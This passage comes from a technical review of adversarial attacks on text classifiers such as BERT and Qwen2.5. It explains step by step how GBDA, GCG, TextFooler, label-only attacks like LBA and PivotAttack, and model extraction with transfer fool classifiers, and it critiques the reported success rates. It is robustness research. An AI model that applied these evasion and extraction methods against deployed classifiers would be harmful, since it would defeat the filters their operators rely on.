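The attack updates the table 100 times, using ten noisy samples each time, and then draws up to 100 texts until the classifier mislabels one. Guo and colleagues report a running time of about 20 seconds per example, similar to BERT-ATTACK. GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and its table needs six million entries for a 200-token review. The tokenizer may also split the finished text differently. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokenizer then splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and the published accuracies already account for it.

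### Results on fine-tuned BERT

Guo and colleagues tested fine-tuned transformers, which HotFlip's original tests did not use. On DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia topics, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 99.2% to 7.1%. The table below gives their results for news topics (AG News) and two sets of reviews (Yelp and IMDB). Each cell shows the accuracy after the attack, the average number of queries where reported, and the similarity score.

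| Attack on fine-tuned BERT | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.1% | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| GBDA, white-box | 2.5%; 0.82 | 4.7%; 0.92 | 3.0%; 0.92 |
| GBDA, transferred from GPT-2 | 8.8%; 107 queries; 0.69 | 2.6%; 43 queries; 0.83 | 8.5%; 116 queries; 0.92 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 10.6%; 213 queries; 0.63 | 5.1%; 273 queries; 0.77 | 11.4%; 454 queries; 0.86 |
| BAE | 13.0%; 419 queries; 0.75 | 12.0%; 434 queries; 0.90 | 24.0%; 592 queries; 0.95 |
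| TextFooler | 12.6%; 357 queries; 0.57 | 6.6%; 743 queries; 0.74 | 13.6%; 1,134 queries; 0.86 |

On all three datasets, the white-box attack GBDA left BERT with lower accuracy than the three black-box attacks did, and its edits had higher similarity scores than those of BERT-ATTACK and TextFooler. On IMDB, BAE's edits had higher similarity scores than GBDA's but fooled the classifier less often.

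These scores come from a sentence encoder, a program that represents a text's meaning as a vector, and do not guarantee that the true label stayed the same. In one published example, GBDA changed a news item about the number of personal computers worldwide into one about "personal consumers" and replaced "PC Market" with "PC Index". GPT-2, the model attacked, changed the item's label from Science to Business with a score of 98%. A reader might well agree with the new label, so the 2.5% accuracy on AG News may overstate the attack's success.

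The attack in the transfer row requires no access to BERT's weights or scores. Guo and colleagues optimised the token probabilities against a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned for the same task, then drew up to 1,000 texts and submitted them to BERT until it misclassified one. The transfer attack needed fewer queries than any of the three black-box attacks and left BERT with lower accuracy on every dataset in the table.

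Guo and colleagues describe this setting as strictly more restrictive than that of earlier black-box attacks because it uses labels without scores. The attacker does see less, but also needs a substitute model fine-tuned for the same task, which TextFooler does not require. The query counts do not include the work done on that substitute.

On Yelp, the transferred attack reduced accuracy to 2.6%, while the white-box attack reduced it to 4.7%. This doesn't show that having less access helps, because the transferred attack could draw ten times as many texts and its edits were less similar to the originals. Guo and colleagues also found that weakening the similarity penalty produced more aggressive edits that transferred better.

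The same probabilities also worked against the transformers ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, reducing their accuracy to between 5.9% and 17.4% across the news and review datasets tested, with 76 to 205 queries on average. Their architectures differ from GPT-2's, so the attack was exploiting weaknesses all these models share.

*Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) uses gradient projection, which alternates between moving embeddings freely and returning them to real tokens. It compares its attack with GBDA. *TextGrad* (2022) uses gradient-driven optimisation to evaluate robustness.

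### Newer tests of gradient attacks

HotFlip's estimate is still used. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) includes HotFlip-guided swaps as its white-box attack on retrievers and on reward models, which score the answers of generative models. A2T-MLM, one of the attacks tested in *WADBERT*, uses the gradient only to decide which words matter most, whereas TextFooler decides this by deleting words. A2T-MLM had a higher success rate than four black-box attacks (TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, BAE and CLARE) on both datasets of web requests. *WADBERT* suggests that the gradient ranking may be the reason, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

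Arockiaraj and colleagues tested more directly what the gradient contributes. They compared trigger words chosen using the gradient with random candidates selected by their effect on the loss, using a simple search for both. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 13.1% with the gradient and 14.6% without it. On negative reviews, it fell to 15.9% and 21.3%. Random search may have done so well because the task was easy. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, Arockiaraj's group allowed words that express sentiment, and one of their gradient-chosen triggers was "sucks lifeless lifeless". A positive review that begins this way may no longer be clearly positive, so some of the apparent errors may not be errors.

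*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these newer tests, on classifiers far bigger than BERT. The classifiers were models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, fine-tuned on tasks that included spam detection and the sentiment of IMDB reviews. The white-box attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text and improves them over several rounds. Each round uses the gradient to pick promising single-token swaps, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. Howe and colleagues checked a sample of the attacked texts by hand to confirm that the true labels had not changed. However, anyone reading the texts would notice the added tokens, which are usually gibberish.

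After ten rounds on IMDB, the median attack success rate was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, and below 20% against the largest, with about 12 billion. But larger models were not consistently harder to fool. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

More computation made the attack stronger against models of every size. A white-box attacker has no query limit, so a success rate measured after ten rounds is weak evidence of what the same attacker could do with a hundred. Within five rounds, adversarial training on attacked texts reduced success rates on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, but running the attack for longer raised them again. At any given model size, the attacker gained more than the defender when both doubled their computation.

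## Black-box attacks that use only queries

An attacker without gradients has to learn from the model's outputs. An attacker who sees scores can tell how far each edit moved the model towards an error, while one who sees only labels can tell only whether the edit caused an error. Attackers search differently in these two settings, and their published success rates are easy to misread when compared side by side.

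### TextFooler, step by step

Attack papers from 2026 still compare their results with TextFooler, the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?*. TextFooler ranks the words of a text by importance, then replaces them one at a time, most important first, until the label changes.

To measure importance, it deletes each word in turn and submits what is left. If *F_y(x)* is the model's score for the true label *y*, the importance of word *i* is the fall in that score when the word disappears:

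$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

For the example review, "a slow but moving film", the results might look like this:

| Word deleted | Positive score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | |
| a | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| but | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| moving | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| film | 0.91 | 0.01 |

When deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. With two labels this doubles the importance, because one score rises by as much as the other falls. Deleting "moving" does not change the label here, since the review stays positive at 0.55.

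TextFooler then removes stop words (common function words such as "the" and "when") from the ranking, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. In the example, it has already used two queries on "a" and "but". An attacker with few queries could have avoided this by removing stop words first.

For the top-ranked word, TextFooler gathers up to 50 candidate replacements from a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, keeping only those whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. A part-of-speech tagger removes candidates of the wrong type, so a verb can't replace a noun. A sentence encoder then compares the text before and after each swap, and TextFooler drops any candidate whose similarity score is below a threshold. The paper's prose describes a comparison with the original text, but its pseudocode compares each candidate with the text as edited so far. Under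 the pseudocode, several small shifts in meaning could add up to a large one without any swap scoring below the threshold.

TextFooler does this filtering without the victim model, then queries the model with the remaining candidates. Suppose these are "touching" and "stirring", and that the victim is a different hypothetical model from the one in the gradient example, so the same swaps have different effects. "A slow but touching film" scores 0.81 and stays positive. "A slow but stirring film" scores 0.46, which changes the label to negative and ends the attack. The attack took eight queries: one for the original review, five for the deletions and two for the candidates.

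If both candidates had changed the label, TextFooler would have kept the one whose text was more similar to the original. If neither had, it would have kept the one with the lower positive score, as long as that score was lower than before the swap, and moved on to "film". The search is greedy. TextFooler does not go back to a word it has replaced or rank the remaining words again after a swap, although the first swap may change how much the other words matter.

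### How a deletion score differs from a gradient

A deletion score measures how much the model's output actually changes when a word is removed (0.37 for "moving"), while a gradient only estimates the effect of a change. However, the attacker will replace the word rather than delete it. The score identifies a word worth attacking but not which synonym will work, so TextFooler has to test the candidates one by one. HotFlip can rank all the candidates at once using its gradient estimate.

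Deleting a word can also leave text unlike ordinary writing, such as "a slow but film", which may account for part of the fall in the score. A word can also seem unimportant because another word supports the same label. In "a moving and touching film", removing either adjective leaves the other to support the positive label, so both deletion scores could be small even though the label depends on the pair.

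To rank words by deletion, a black-box attacker must query the model once for every word, which a white-box attacker can avoid by inspecting the gradients. *Is BERT Really Robust?* calls choosing the important words trivial for a white-box attacker, but this overstates how reliable gradients are, as the misleading rankings in the previous section show.

The ranking is worth the extra queries. In the paper's experiments, replacing it with a random choice of words, while keeping the share of changed words the same, left BERT's accuracy after the attack at 68.3% on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% for the full method. On news topics it was 80.8%, compared with 12.5%. Most of TextFooler's strength therefore comes from using the classifier's scores to choose which words to change.

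### TextFooler against fine-tuned BERT

On MR, a dataset of short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, or about three per review. On IMDB, whose reviews average 215 words, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 per review. These are attack success rates of roughly 87% and 85%.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy below the 10% highlighted in the paper on only one of the four sentiment and topic datasets. That was Yelp reviews, where accuracy fell to 6.6%. Two older networks were easier to fool. On MR, the attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to 2.8% and a recurrent network's to 3.1%, compared with 11.5% for BERT. Adding TextFooler's adversarial examples to BERT's training data raised its accuracy under attack on MR only to 18.7%.

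The attack uses most of its queries to test candidates. Ranking takes about 21 of the 166 queries per text on MR and about 216 of the 1,134 on IMDB. Across the paper's classification datasets, attacking BERT took between five and just over eight queries per word.

For the paper, people also checked 100 edited MR reviews, with two native English speakers on each task. They gave the edited reviews an average of 4.01 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 4.22 for the originals. The labels they chose for the original and edited versions agreed 92% of the time. The edited reviews averaged 0.91 for similarity in meaning to the originals, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

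TextFooler had made those reviews to fool the recurrent network, not BERT. In one of them, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully", but the remark about the film's characters was still unfavourable. The edits that fooled BERT changed slightly more words on average (16.7% against 14.9%) and had slightly lower similarity scores, so people might have judged them less favourably. Even at 92% agreement, the true label may have changed in about one edited review in twelve, and those reviews would not count as adversarial examples.

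A synonym list offers the same replacements for a word whatever sentence it appears in. BERT-ATTACK and BAE, both from 2020, instead use BERT's ability to predict hidden words to find replacements that suit the context. BAE masks the word first, while BERT-ATTACK leaves it in place. A replacement that fits the context can still change the meaning, as when "boring" replaces "moving" in "a moving film". Both attacks still need the victim model's scores to decide which words to replace and which replacements to keep.

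### When every answer is the same label

If the interface returned only labels, the original review and all five deletions would come back as "positive". The attacker would not see the score fall from 0.92 to 0.55 when "moving" was deleted, and so would learn nothing from the six queries about which word to change.

An attacker who tried replacements at random would still find "stirring" fairly soon, because one swap is enough in this review. Many texts are harder to attack. If a review needs three swaps, the classifier still returns the original label after the first two, so the attacker cannot tell a useful swap from a useless one.

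Attackers usually get around this by first changing many words at once, with little concern for quality, until the model gives a wrong label. They then try to undo or improve individual changes, and the result of each attempt is informative. If the label stays wrong, the change was unnecessary or the improvement is safe, but if the correct label returns, that step went too far.

In the example, the attacker might begin with "a sluggish but stirring movie", which the model labels negative. Restoring "film" and then "slow" leaves the label negative each time, so both words stay. The only remaining change is "stirring", and undoing it would give back the original review, which the attacker already knows is positive. The attacker has used three queries to reach the same one-word edit that TextFooler found, not counting any failed attempts at a starting text. In longer texts, the order of the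 steps can matter, because if either of two changes would fool the model alone, the attacker keeps whichever one it tests last, even if the other would have read better.

Maheshwary and colleagues introduced the starting step that most later attacks share, which is to replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes. They then improved the result with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines edited texts and selects the best. Maintaining a population of these texts takes many queries.

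TextHoaxer, the attack that Ye and colleagues published in 2022, keeps only one edited text. It represents each replacement as a displacement from the original word's vector. At each step it nudges these displacements in a random direction, *u*, and builds the corresponding real text, *v*, making sure that the model still mislabels it. If *s* is the similarity score, *x* the original text, *x′* the current edit and *β* the size of the nudge, the estimated slope for word *i* is

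$$g_i = -\frac{s(x, v) - s(x, x')}{\beta}\, u_i$$

If a small trial shift in the word embeddings makes the text more similar to the original, TextHoaxer shifts them further in the same direction. Otherwise, it shifts them the opposite way. Two penalties discourage distant replacements and large numbers of changed words. Papers call the method gradient-based, referring to the gradient of the similarity score, which the attacker computes locally. The victim model supplies only labels.

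With a budget of 1,000 queries, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words in MR reviews to fool BERT, while the genetic algorithm changed 14.5%. TextHoaxer's edits also had higher similarity scores (0.67 against 0.63). But the two attacks tied for first when Ye and colleagues asked participants to rank six attacks by how well their edited texts kept the meaning of 20 originals. Both had an average rank of 3.39, and the worst of the six averaged 3.67.

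### LBA: spending queries only on promising edits

A thousand queries per review is a large budget. LBA, a 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues (not the group behind GBDA), aims to produce small edits with far fewer queries. It uses the same random start, then uses its remaining queries to improve the edit.

At each step, LBA picks one of the positions that the start changed and proposes another synonym there. It decides whether the proposal deserves a query by calculating a value that needs no access to the victim model:

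$$\pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x', x)$$

*A* rises with the number of times changes at this position have accompanied a wrong label earlier in the attack. It is a rough substitute for the importance ranking, which labels don't reveal directly. *Q* measures the quality of the edit as a weighted sum: 0.50 for reducing the number of changed words, 0.25 for the similarity score, 0.15 for adding no grammatical errors and 0.10 for the text's probability under a language model.

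LBA then compares the proposal *x′* with the current text, written here as *x\**, and computes an acceptance rate:

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\, g(x' \mid x^*)}\right)$$

The *g* terms depend on how similar each of the two texts is to the original. LBA accepts the proposal if *α* exceeds a random number, so it occasionally accepts a weaker proposal, which keeps the search from converging too early. It queries the model only with accepted proposals. When the model still gives a wrong label, LBA also tries to restore original words. It can return to any of the changed positions later, whereas the earlier attacks finish with one position before moving to the next.

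The acceptance rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way of drawing from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. Guo and colleagues cite its convergence guarantees, but these apply to very long runs and offer little assurance for an attack that stops after 50 queries, so the case for LBA depends on its experiments.

They took 500 texts from each of four datasets and set three budgets for each, based on how many queries TextFooler usually needs. Queries used for the random start count toward these budgets. The table gives the results against BERT, and the three figures in each cell are ordered from the smallest budget to the largest.

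| Dataset | Query budget | Success, all label-only attacks | Words changed, LBA | Success, TextFooler | Words changed, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 / 100 / 150 | 90.66% / 93.57% / 94.61% | 14.03% / 12.41% / 12.05% | 13.69% / 51.87% / 73.24% | 11.39% / 13.90% / 14.89% |
| AG News | 100 / 200 / 300 | 77.97% / 86.02% / 87.71% | 14.30% / 13.66% / 12.74% | 16.10% / 36.23% / 55.93% | 6.27% / 10.21% / 14.38% |
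| Yelp | 200 / 400 / 600 | 97.13% / 99.38% / 99.59% | 8.15% / 7.26% / 6.59% | 32.24% / 63.04% / 80.08% | 7.67% / 8.04% / 8.31% |
| IMDB | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 87.31% / 88.81% / 93.28% | 4.21% / 3.89% / 3.68% | 40.30% / 66.04% / 75.00% | 3.06% / 4.45% / 5.38% |

LBA has the same success rate as the four label-only attacks it was compared with, because all five begin with the same random start, but it changes fewer words. Averaged over the four datasets at the smallest budget, LBA changed 10.2% of the words, compared with 19.6% for TextHoaxer and 31.8% for the genetic algorithm.

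In one published example, a reviewer had called a film the best espionage picture in weeks. LBA made BERT label the review negative by replacing "best" with "preferable", whereas TextHoaxer's version of the same sentence begins "sorta manages to eloped the cuffed of its singly".

The paper also reports attacks on generative chat models used as classifiers. With 50 queries on MR, the label-only attacks succeeded on 71.68% of reviews against a model the paper calls GPT-4o, and LBA changed 19.78% of the words. With 200 queries on Yelp, the success rate was 50.74%. These results come from prompting general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuned ones.

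### Whether LBA's edits keep the true label

Success in the table means only that BERT's label changed. To check whether the attacks preserved the true label, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label the texts edited under the smallest budget. They also asked ten volunteers to label reviews edited under the middle budget, 50 per attack from each of two datasets. The table shows how often these labels matched the dataset's.

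| | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unedited texts | 91.5% | 89.4% | 98.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, LBA's texts | 66.2% | 87.4% | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| Volunteers, LBA's texts | 70.4% | Not tested | Not tested | 90.6% |

LBA had the best scores of the five label-only attacks in every test, though on MR its lead over TextHoaxer in GPT-4o's labels was 0.09 percentage points. Most of the labels appear to survive the edits on IMDB, where about one word in 25 is changed, but on MR they often do not. The volunteers agreed with the dataset's label on MR 70.4% of the time, when random guessing between two labels would agree 50% of the time. This suggests that many of the apparent successes on MR are not adversarial examples, although the paper presents the figure as confirmation that LBA preserves the original meaning.

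The number is uncertain because the results do not include the volunteers' accuracy on unedited reviews. Some of their disagreements with the labels would probably have occurred without the edits, since GPT-4o also missed 8.5% of the original MR labels. If the edits caused the whole gap, a reported success rate of about 94% with 100 queries would fall to roughly 66%.

GPT-4o is also a flawed judge of true labels because, according to the same paper, such edits can fool it too. An edit that misled both BERT and GPT-4o would count against LBA even if every human reader still saw a favourable review. GPT-4o rated 38.0% of LBA's MR reviews, 15.5% of its news items and 68.0% of its IMDB reviews as fully understandable. The human figures are the better guide, although 50 reviews per dataset is a small sample.

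### Why seeing less seems to work better

In the first row of the LBA results, with 50 queries on MR, attackers who saw only labels succeeded on 90.66% of the reviews, while TextFooler, which had access to every score, succeeded on 13.69%. This gap must come from differences in what the two attacks do, not from the extra information, because an attacker with score access can always ignore the scores and run a label-only attack.

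Part of the difference between TextFooler and the random-start attack is how they use their queries. On a 20-word review, TextFooler uses about 21 of its 50 queries to rank the words. The remaining 29 may not be enough to test every replacement for the top-ranked word, which can have up to 50 candidates. The random-start attack skips the ranking and changes one word after another until the label flips, which already counts as a success. It uses all later queries to make the edit smaller.

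The two attacks also accept different edits. TextFooler rejects any replacement that brings the similarity score below its threshold, and stops if no acceptable replacement works. The random start checks parts of speech but, as Guo and colleagues describe it, sets no minimum similarity. With a budget of only 50 queries, few remain to improve the altered text. When its budget ran out, the genetic algorithm had changed 31% of the words, and the other three earlier attacks had changed between 21% and 26%.

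LBA complicates this explanation because its final edits are not much larger than TextFooler's. On all four datasets, it changed more words than TextFooler at the smallest budget and fewer at the largest. But the averages at the smallest budget are hard to compare. On MR, TextFooler's 11.39% covers only the few reviews it flipped, which were probably the easiest, while LBA's 14.03% covers nine reviews in ten. The number of changed words also doesn't measure how much each replacement changes the original meaning.

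An experiment by Ye and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the starting point. They gave TextFooler only labels and the same random start as the label-only attacks, with 1,000 queries. BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 1.0%. On the same 1,000 reviews, TextFooler had left BERT at 11.5% when it had full access to the scores but started from the original text. The new starting point made the attack stronger, since losing the scores would not have helped TextFooler. It also preserved less of the original meaning. The average similarity score fell from 0.65 to 0.57, although the share of changed words was nearly the same (16.3% against 16.7%).

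Ye and colleagues state that the shared starting point fixes the accuracy after the attack, so they compare the methods only on similarity and words changed. A reader who sees "90.66%" next to "13.69%" in a table does not get this explanation. The comparison would be fair if both attacks had to meet the same minimum similarity and the same limit on changed words, and any attempt that missed either one counted as a failure.

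### PivotAttack: starting from the original text

In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present a label-only attack that stays close to the original text. It looks for what they call a pivot set, a small group of words that keep the model's label from changing. They argue that starting from a heavily edited text and working back toward the original wastes queries and damages the text.

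The method gets round the problem of identical answers by hiding many words at once. Deleting one word from "a slow but moving film" never changes the label, but hiding three or four of them sometimes will. Suppose the attacker keeps "moving", hides a random selection of the other words and finds that nine versions out of ten remain positive. Keeping "slow" instead leaves only three out of ten positive. The labels alone have now revealed that the prediction depends on "moving". For a set of words *S*, the quantity to estimate is

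$$p_S = P\big(f(z) = f(x)\big)$$

where *z* is a random altered version of the text *x* that keeps every word in *S*. PivotAttack adds words to the set until *p_S* passes 0.85 or the queries set aside for this stage run out. In an MR review fragment about "one great character interaction", it first chose "great" and then added "character". Because it judges words as a group, it can find combinations that TextFooler's one-at-a-time deletions would miss, such as the two adjectives in "a moving and touching film".

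Each estimate takes several queries, so PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem and gives more queries to the sets whose ranking is still in doubt. This stage can use up to 80% of the query budget. The attack then replaces the pivot words with close synonyms, skipping any edit that would change too large a share of the text.

Liang and colleagues call the estimation rigorous and quote a mathematical guarantee for it. With the settings they used, the guarantee is nearly meaningless, because it gives only a probability of at least 15% that the chosen set's *p_S* will be within 0.9 of the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own test suggests that choosing the set this way helps moderately. Against a recurrent network on MR, the attack succeeded 50.6% of the time with the pivot set and 46.0% with a randomly chosen set.

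With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack succeeded against fine-tuned BERT on 47.5% of MR reviews, changing 5.9% of the words. On Yelp it succeeded on only 9.7%, changing 1.0%. Both rates are far below those in the LBA table, probably because of a limit on how many words could be changed. Both papers include results for LeapAttack, an older label-only method, against BERT on the same dataset with the same query budget. Guo and colleagues report that it succeeds on 93.57% of MR reviews and changes 16.96% of the words. Liang and colleagues, who refer to a cap on changed words, report 37.6% and 5.0%. The two groups trained or obtained their BERT models separately, so the cap may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains most of it.

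Liang and colleagues also attacked one larger language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned as a classifier. They kept its original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights. The model answered by generating the number of a label. The table compares it with the same model prompted without fine-tuning, again with 100 queries.

| PivotAttack's success rate | MR | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon | Yahoo topics |
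|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 47.5% | 30.6% | 9.7% | 15.5% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5, prompt only | 44.1% | 52.6% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 32.1% | 29.6% | 3.9% | 6.5% | 46.2% |

The attacker's success rate was lower against the fine-tuned model on all five datasets. This may be partly because the fine-tuned model was better at the task. On MR, its accuracy before any attack was 97.0%, compared with 79.7% for the prompted version and 85.0% for BERT. When a model classifies a review correctly by a wide margin, an attacker has to shift its output further to cause an error.

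The Yahoo success rates may overstate the effect of the attack. The dataset has ten topics, and the prompted model chose the right one only 23.7% of the time, while the fine-tuned model did so 64.0% of the time. Liang and colleagues define the success rate as the proportion of examples misclassified, which leaves unclear whether it includes texts the model already got wrong. If it does, much of the 93.5% and 46.2% success rates would be error that existed before the attack.

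PivotAttack had the highest success rate of eight label-only attacks against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on every dataset. It led the next best attack by 2.8 percentage points on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and by 2.1 on MR, but by only 0.2 on Yelp and Amazon and 0.4 on Yahoo. Each test set had about 1,000 texts, so a lead of 0.2 points is about two texts, and the ranking on the last three datasets could easily change with another sample. The low success rates are more informative than the ranking. With 100 queries and few permitted changes, no attack succeeded on more than 4% of Yelp reviews or 7% of Amazon reviews.

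## Attacks through substitute models and public base models

The attacks in the previous section need new queries to the victim model for every text they edit. An attacker can instead train or download a substitute model, attack it with full access to its weights, and submit only the finished text to the victim. This lets the attacker use gradient methods such as HotFlip by computing the gradients on the substitute. The attack succeeds if the edit transfers, meaning that a text edited to fool the substitute also fools the victim.

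### What has to carry over

According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a model can serve as a substitute if it solves the same classification problem as the victim and the attacker knows its parameters. An attack that works on the substitute can still fail on the victim, because two sentiment models can agree on almost every ordinary review but disagree on edited ones. For an attack to transfer, the models' decision boundaries, which separate texts that get different labels, also have to be similar near the text under attack.

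Suppose a substitute gives "a slow but touching film" a positive score of 0.45 and "a slow but stirring film" a score of 0.25. Both edits fool the substitute, but the victim in the TextFooler example gave the same texts scores of 0.81 and 0.46, so only the "stirring" edit transfers. An attacker who cannot query the victim should therefore prefer edits that fool the substitute by a wide margin.

Training the substitute on data similar to the victim's tends to bring their decision boundaries closer together. By contrast, a substitute trained on reviews of kitchen equipment may not have learned that "slow" is a criticism in a film review. The edit also has to work with the victim's tokenizer, since a typo that one model splits into misleading pieces may not affect another model.

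The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) reports that untargeted adversarial examples transfer much better than targeted ones, and that attacks on text lose much of their success when the architecture and data change. *BERT-ATTACK* found less transfer in text classification than in language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, but *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) found more transfer on Yelp reviews than on an inference dataset.

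### Training the substitute on the victim's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained substitutes on labels that they obtained from the victim. Their victims classified images, and the attacker used only the top label. The attack starts with a small set of images, has the victim label them and trains a substitute on the results. It then makes a new image from each existing one:

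$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x F_{\tilde{y}}(x)\big)$$

Here *ỹ* is the victim's label for *x*, *F* is the substitute's score for that label, λ is the step size, and sgn keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient. The step moves each image in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output, so the victim's label for the new image helps locate the boundary. Every round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

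A substitute can be much less accurate than its victim and still produce adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. In one attack, the victim was a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a commercial service. A substitute whose training began with 150 images from the dataset's test set classified 81.20% of digits correctly, and the victim misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images made with it. When training began instead with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was 67.00% and the victim misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial images.

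Attacking through a substitute can work better than direct access to the victim. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with small adversarial changes. Attacks computed from the classifier's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those computed from a substitute's gradients fooled it 38.54% of the time. The researchers attribute this to gradient masking, in which training hid the directions useful to an attacker without removing the weakness. Training with larger changes reduced both rates to about 1%.

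The formula cannot produce new training texts, because words cannot change by small steps. Attackers can query a text classifier with real texts instead. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) did this to four BERT classifiers that returned a score for every label. They queried the news classifier with CNN and Daily Mail articles and the other three with Amazon reviews, then fine-tuned a public BERT model on the scores. This process is called model extraction. They then used the extracted model's gradients to find the most influential tokens and added typos to them.

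The table shows their results when the number of queries equalled the size of the victim's training set. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial texts, made using the extracted model, that the victim misclassified.

| | Trustpilot reviews | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Blog topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 22,142 | 520,000 | 112,000 | 7,098 |
| Estimated cost at Google's prices | $22 | $520 | $112 | $7 |
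| Victim's accuracy | 85.5% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Extracted model's accuracy | 85.3% | 94.1% | 90.5% | 88.2% |
| Transfer rate, gradient-guided typos | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
| Transfer rate, TextFooler's edits | 27.5% | 17.3% | 18.5% | 34.7% |
| Transfer rate, typos, victim returns only labels | 40.2% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 51.4% |

The attacker makes the extraction queries only once. In the GBDA comparison, TextFooler needed an average of 357 queries to attack one AG News item, so 112,000 queries would cover about 314 items. With an extracted model, the attacker can edit any number of items and submit each one once. Because the extraction queries are unrelated articles, a service that looks for many near-identical texts would probably not notice them.

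Fewer queries may be enough. With a tenth as many, the extracted Yelp model was still 92.4% accurate, although the accuracy of the blog model, trained on only about 710 answers, fell to 36.8%. He and colleagues do not report transfer rates for these models. Using five times the original number of queries raised the transfer rate by between 6 and 12 percentage points on three of the four datasets, which suggests that attacks transfer better when the extracted model imitates the target more closely.

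He et al. credit the extracted model with more than doubling the transfer rate in the best case. But TextFooler and the other attacks in that comparison also made their edits on the extracted model. The comparison therefore shows that gradient-guided typos transferred better than other edits, but not whether a model trained on the victim's answers is a better substitute than one trained on ordinary labelled data. He et al. also report no human labels for the edited texts, so some of the typos may have obscured the words that decided the true label.

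Hiding the scores lowered the transfer rates by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the attack remained serious. Adding heavy noise to the scores lowered the transfer rates further, to between 17% and 33%, but made the service much less useful. The news classifier's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 76.4%. The model extracted from its noisy answers still reached 89.0%, probably because random errors cancel out over thousands of training texts.

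### Whether a shared base model raises transfer

Many text classifiers are fine-tuned from the same few public models, so an attacker who does not know the base can guess a popular one. Attackers did not have this advantage against most of the victims in the image experiments. If queries are available, the attacker can also train several substitutes and keep the one whose adversarial examples fool the victim most often, an approach that Papernot and colleagues suggest for choosing an architecture.

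He and colleagues used gradient-guided typos to test matched and mismatched base models on AG News. RoBERTa and XLNet are related to BERT but have different tokenizers and pre-training. The table shows the transfer rates.

| Victim's base model | BERT-base substitute | BERT-large substitute |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 47.5% | 37.2% |
| BERT-large | 42.7% | 59.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 36.4% | Not tested |
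| RoBERTa-large | 27.7% | Not tested |
| XLNet-base | 34.4% | Not tested |
| XLNet-large | 32.7% | Not tested |

The top two rows are the best evidence that a shared base helps, because each compares different substitutes against the same victim base. Matching the base raised the transfer rate by 10.3 percentage points against BERT-base and by 16.6 against BERT-large. The lower rates for RoBERTa and XLNet are harder to interpret because He et al. attacked these victims only through a BERT-base substitute, and the victims themselves may have been harder to fool.

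The results also do not show which shared property matters, because a matched pair has the same architecture, tokenizer and starting weights. One way to separate these effects would be to compare two BERT models of the same size, pretrained on the same text from different random weights. The two sizes of BERT normally use the same vocabulary, so the tokenizer probably does not explain the gap between them. The tokenizer could matter more for RoBERTa and XLNet, especially since the edits were typos, which tokenizers split in different ways. Synonym swaps might depend less on a matching tokenizer.

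*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) found that adversarial examples transfer better within a class of architectures than between classes. Its BERT class combines BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which have similar architectures but separately trained weights, so the finding does not test the effect of a shared base model. The paper also found that pre-trained models resisted transferred examples better than other models did.

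A matching base model helps but is not essential. Even with the worst pairing in the table, the attack fooled the victim more than a quarter of the time, and GBDA's edits transferred from GPT-2 to BERT when the attacker could submit many drafts of each text.

### Attacking without any queries

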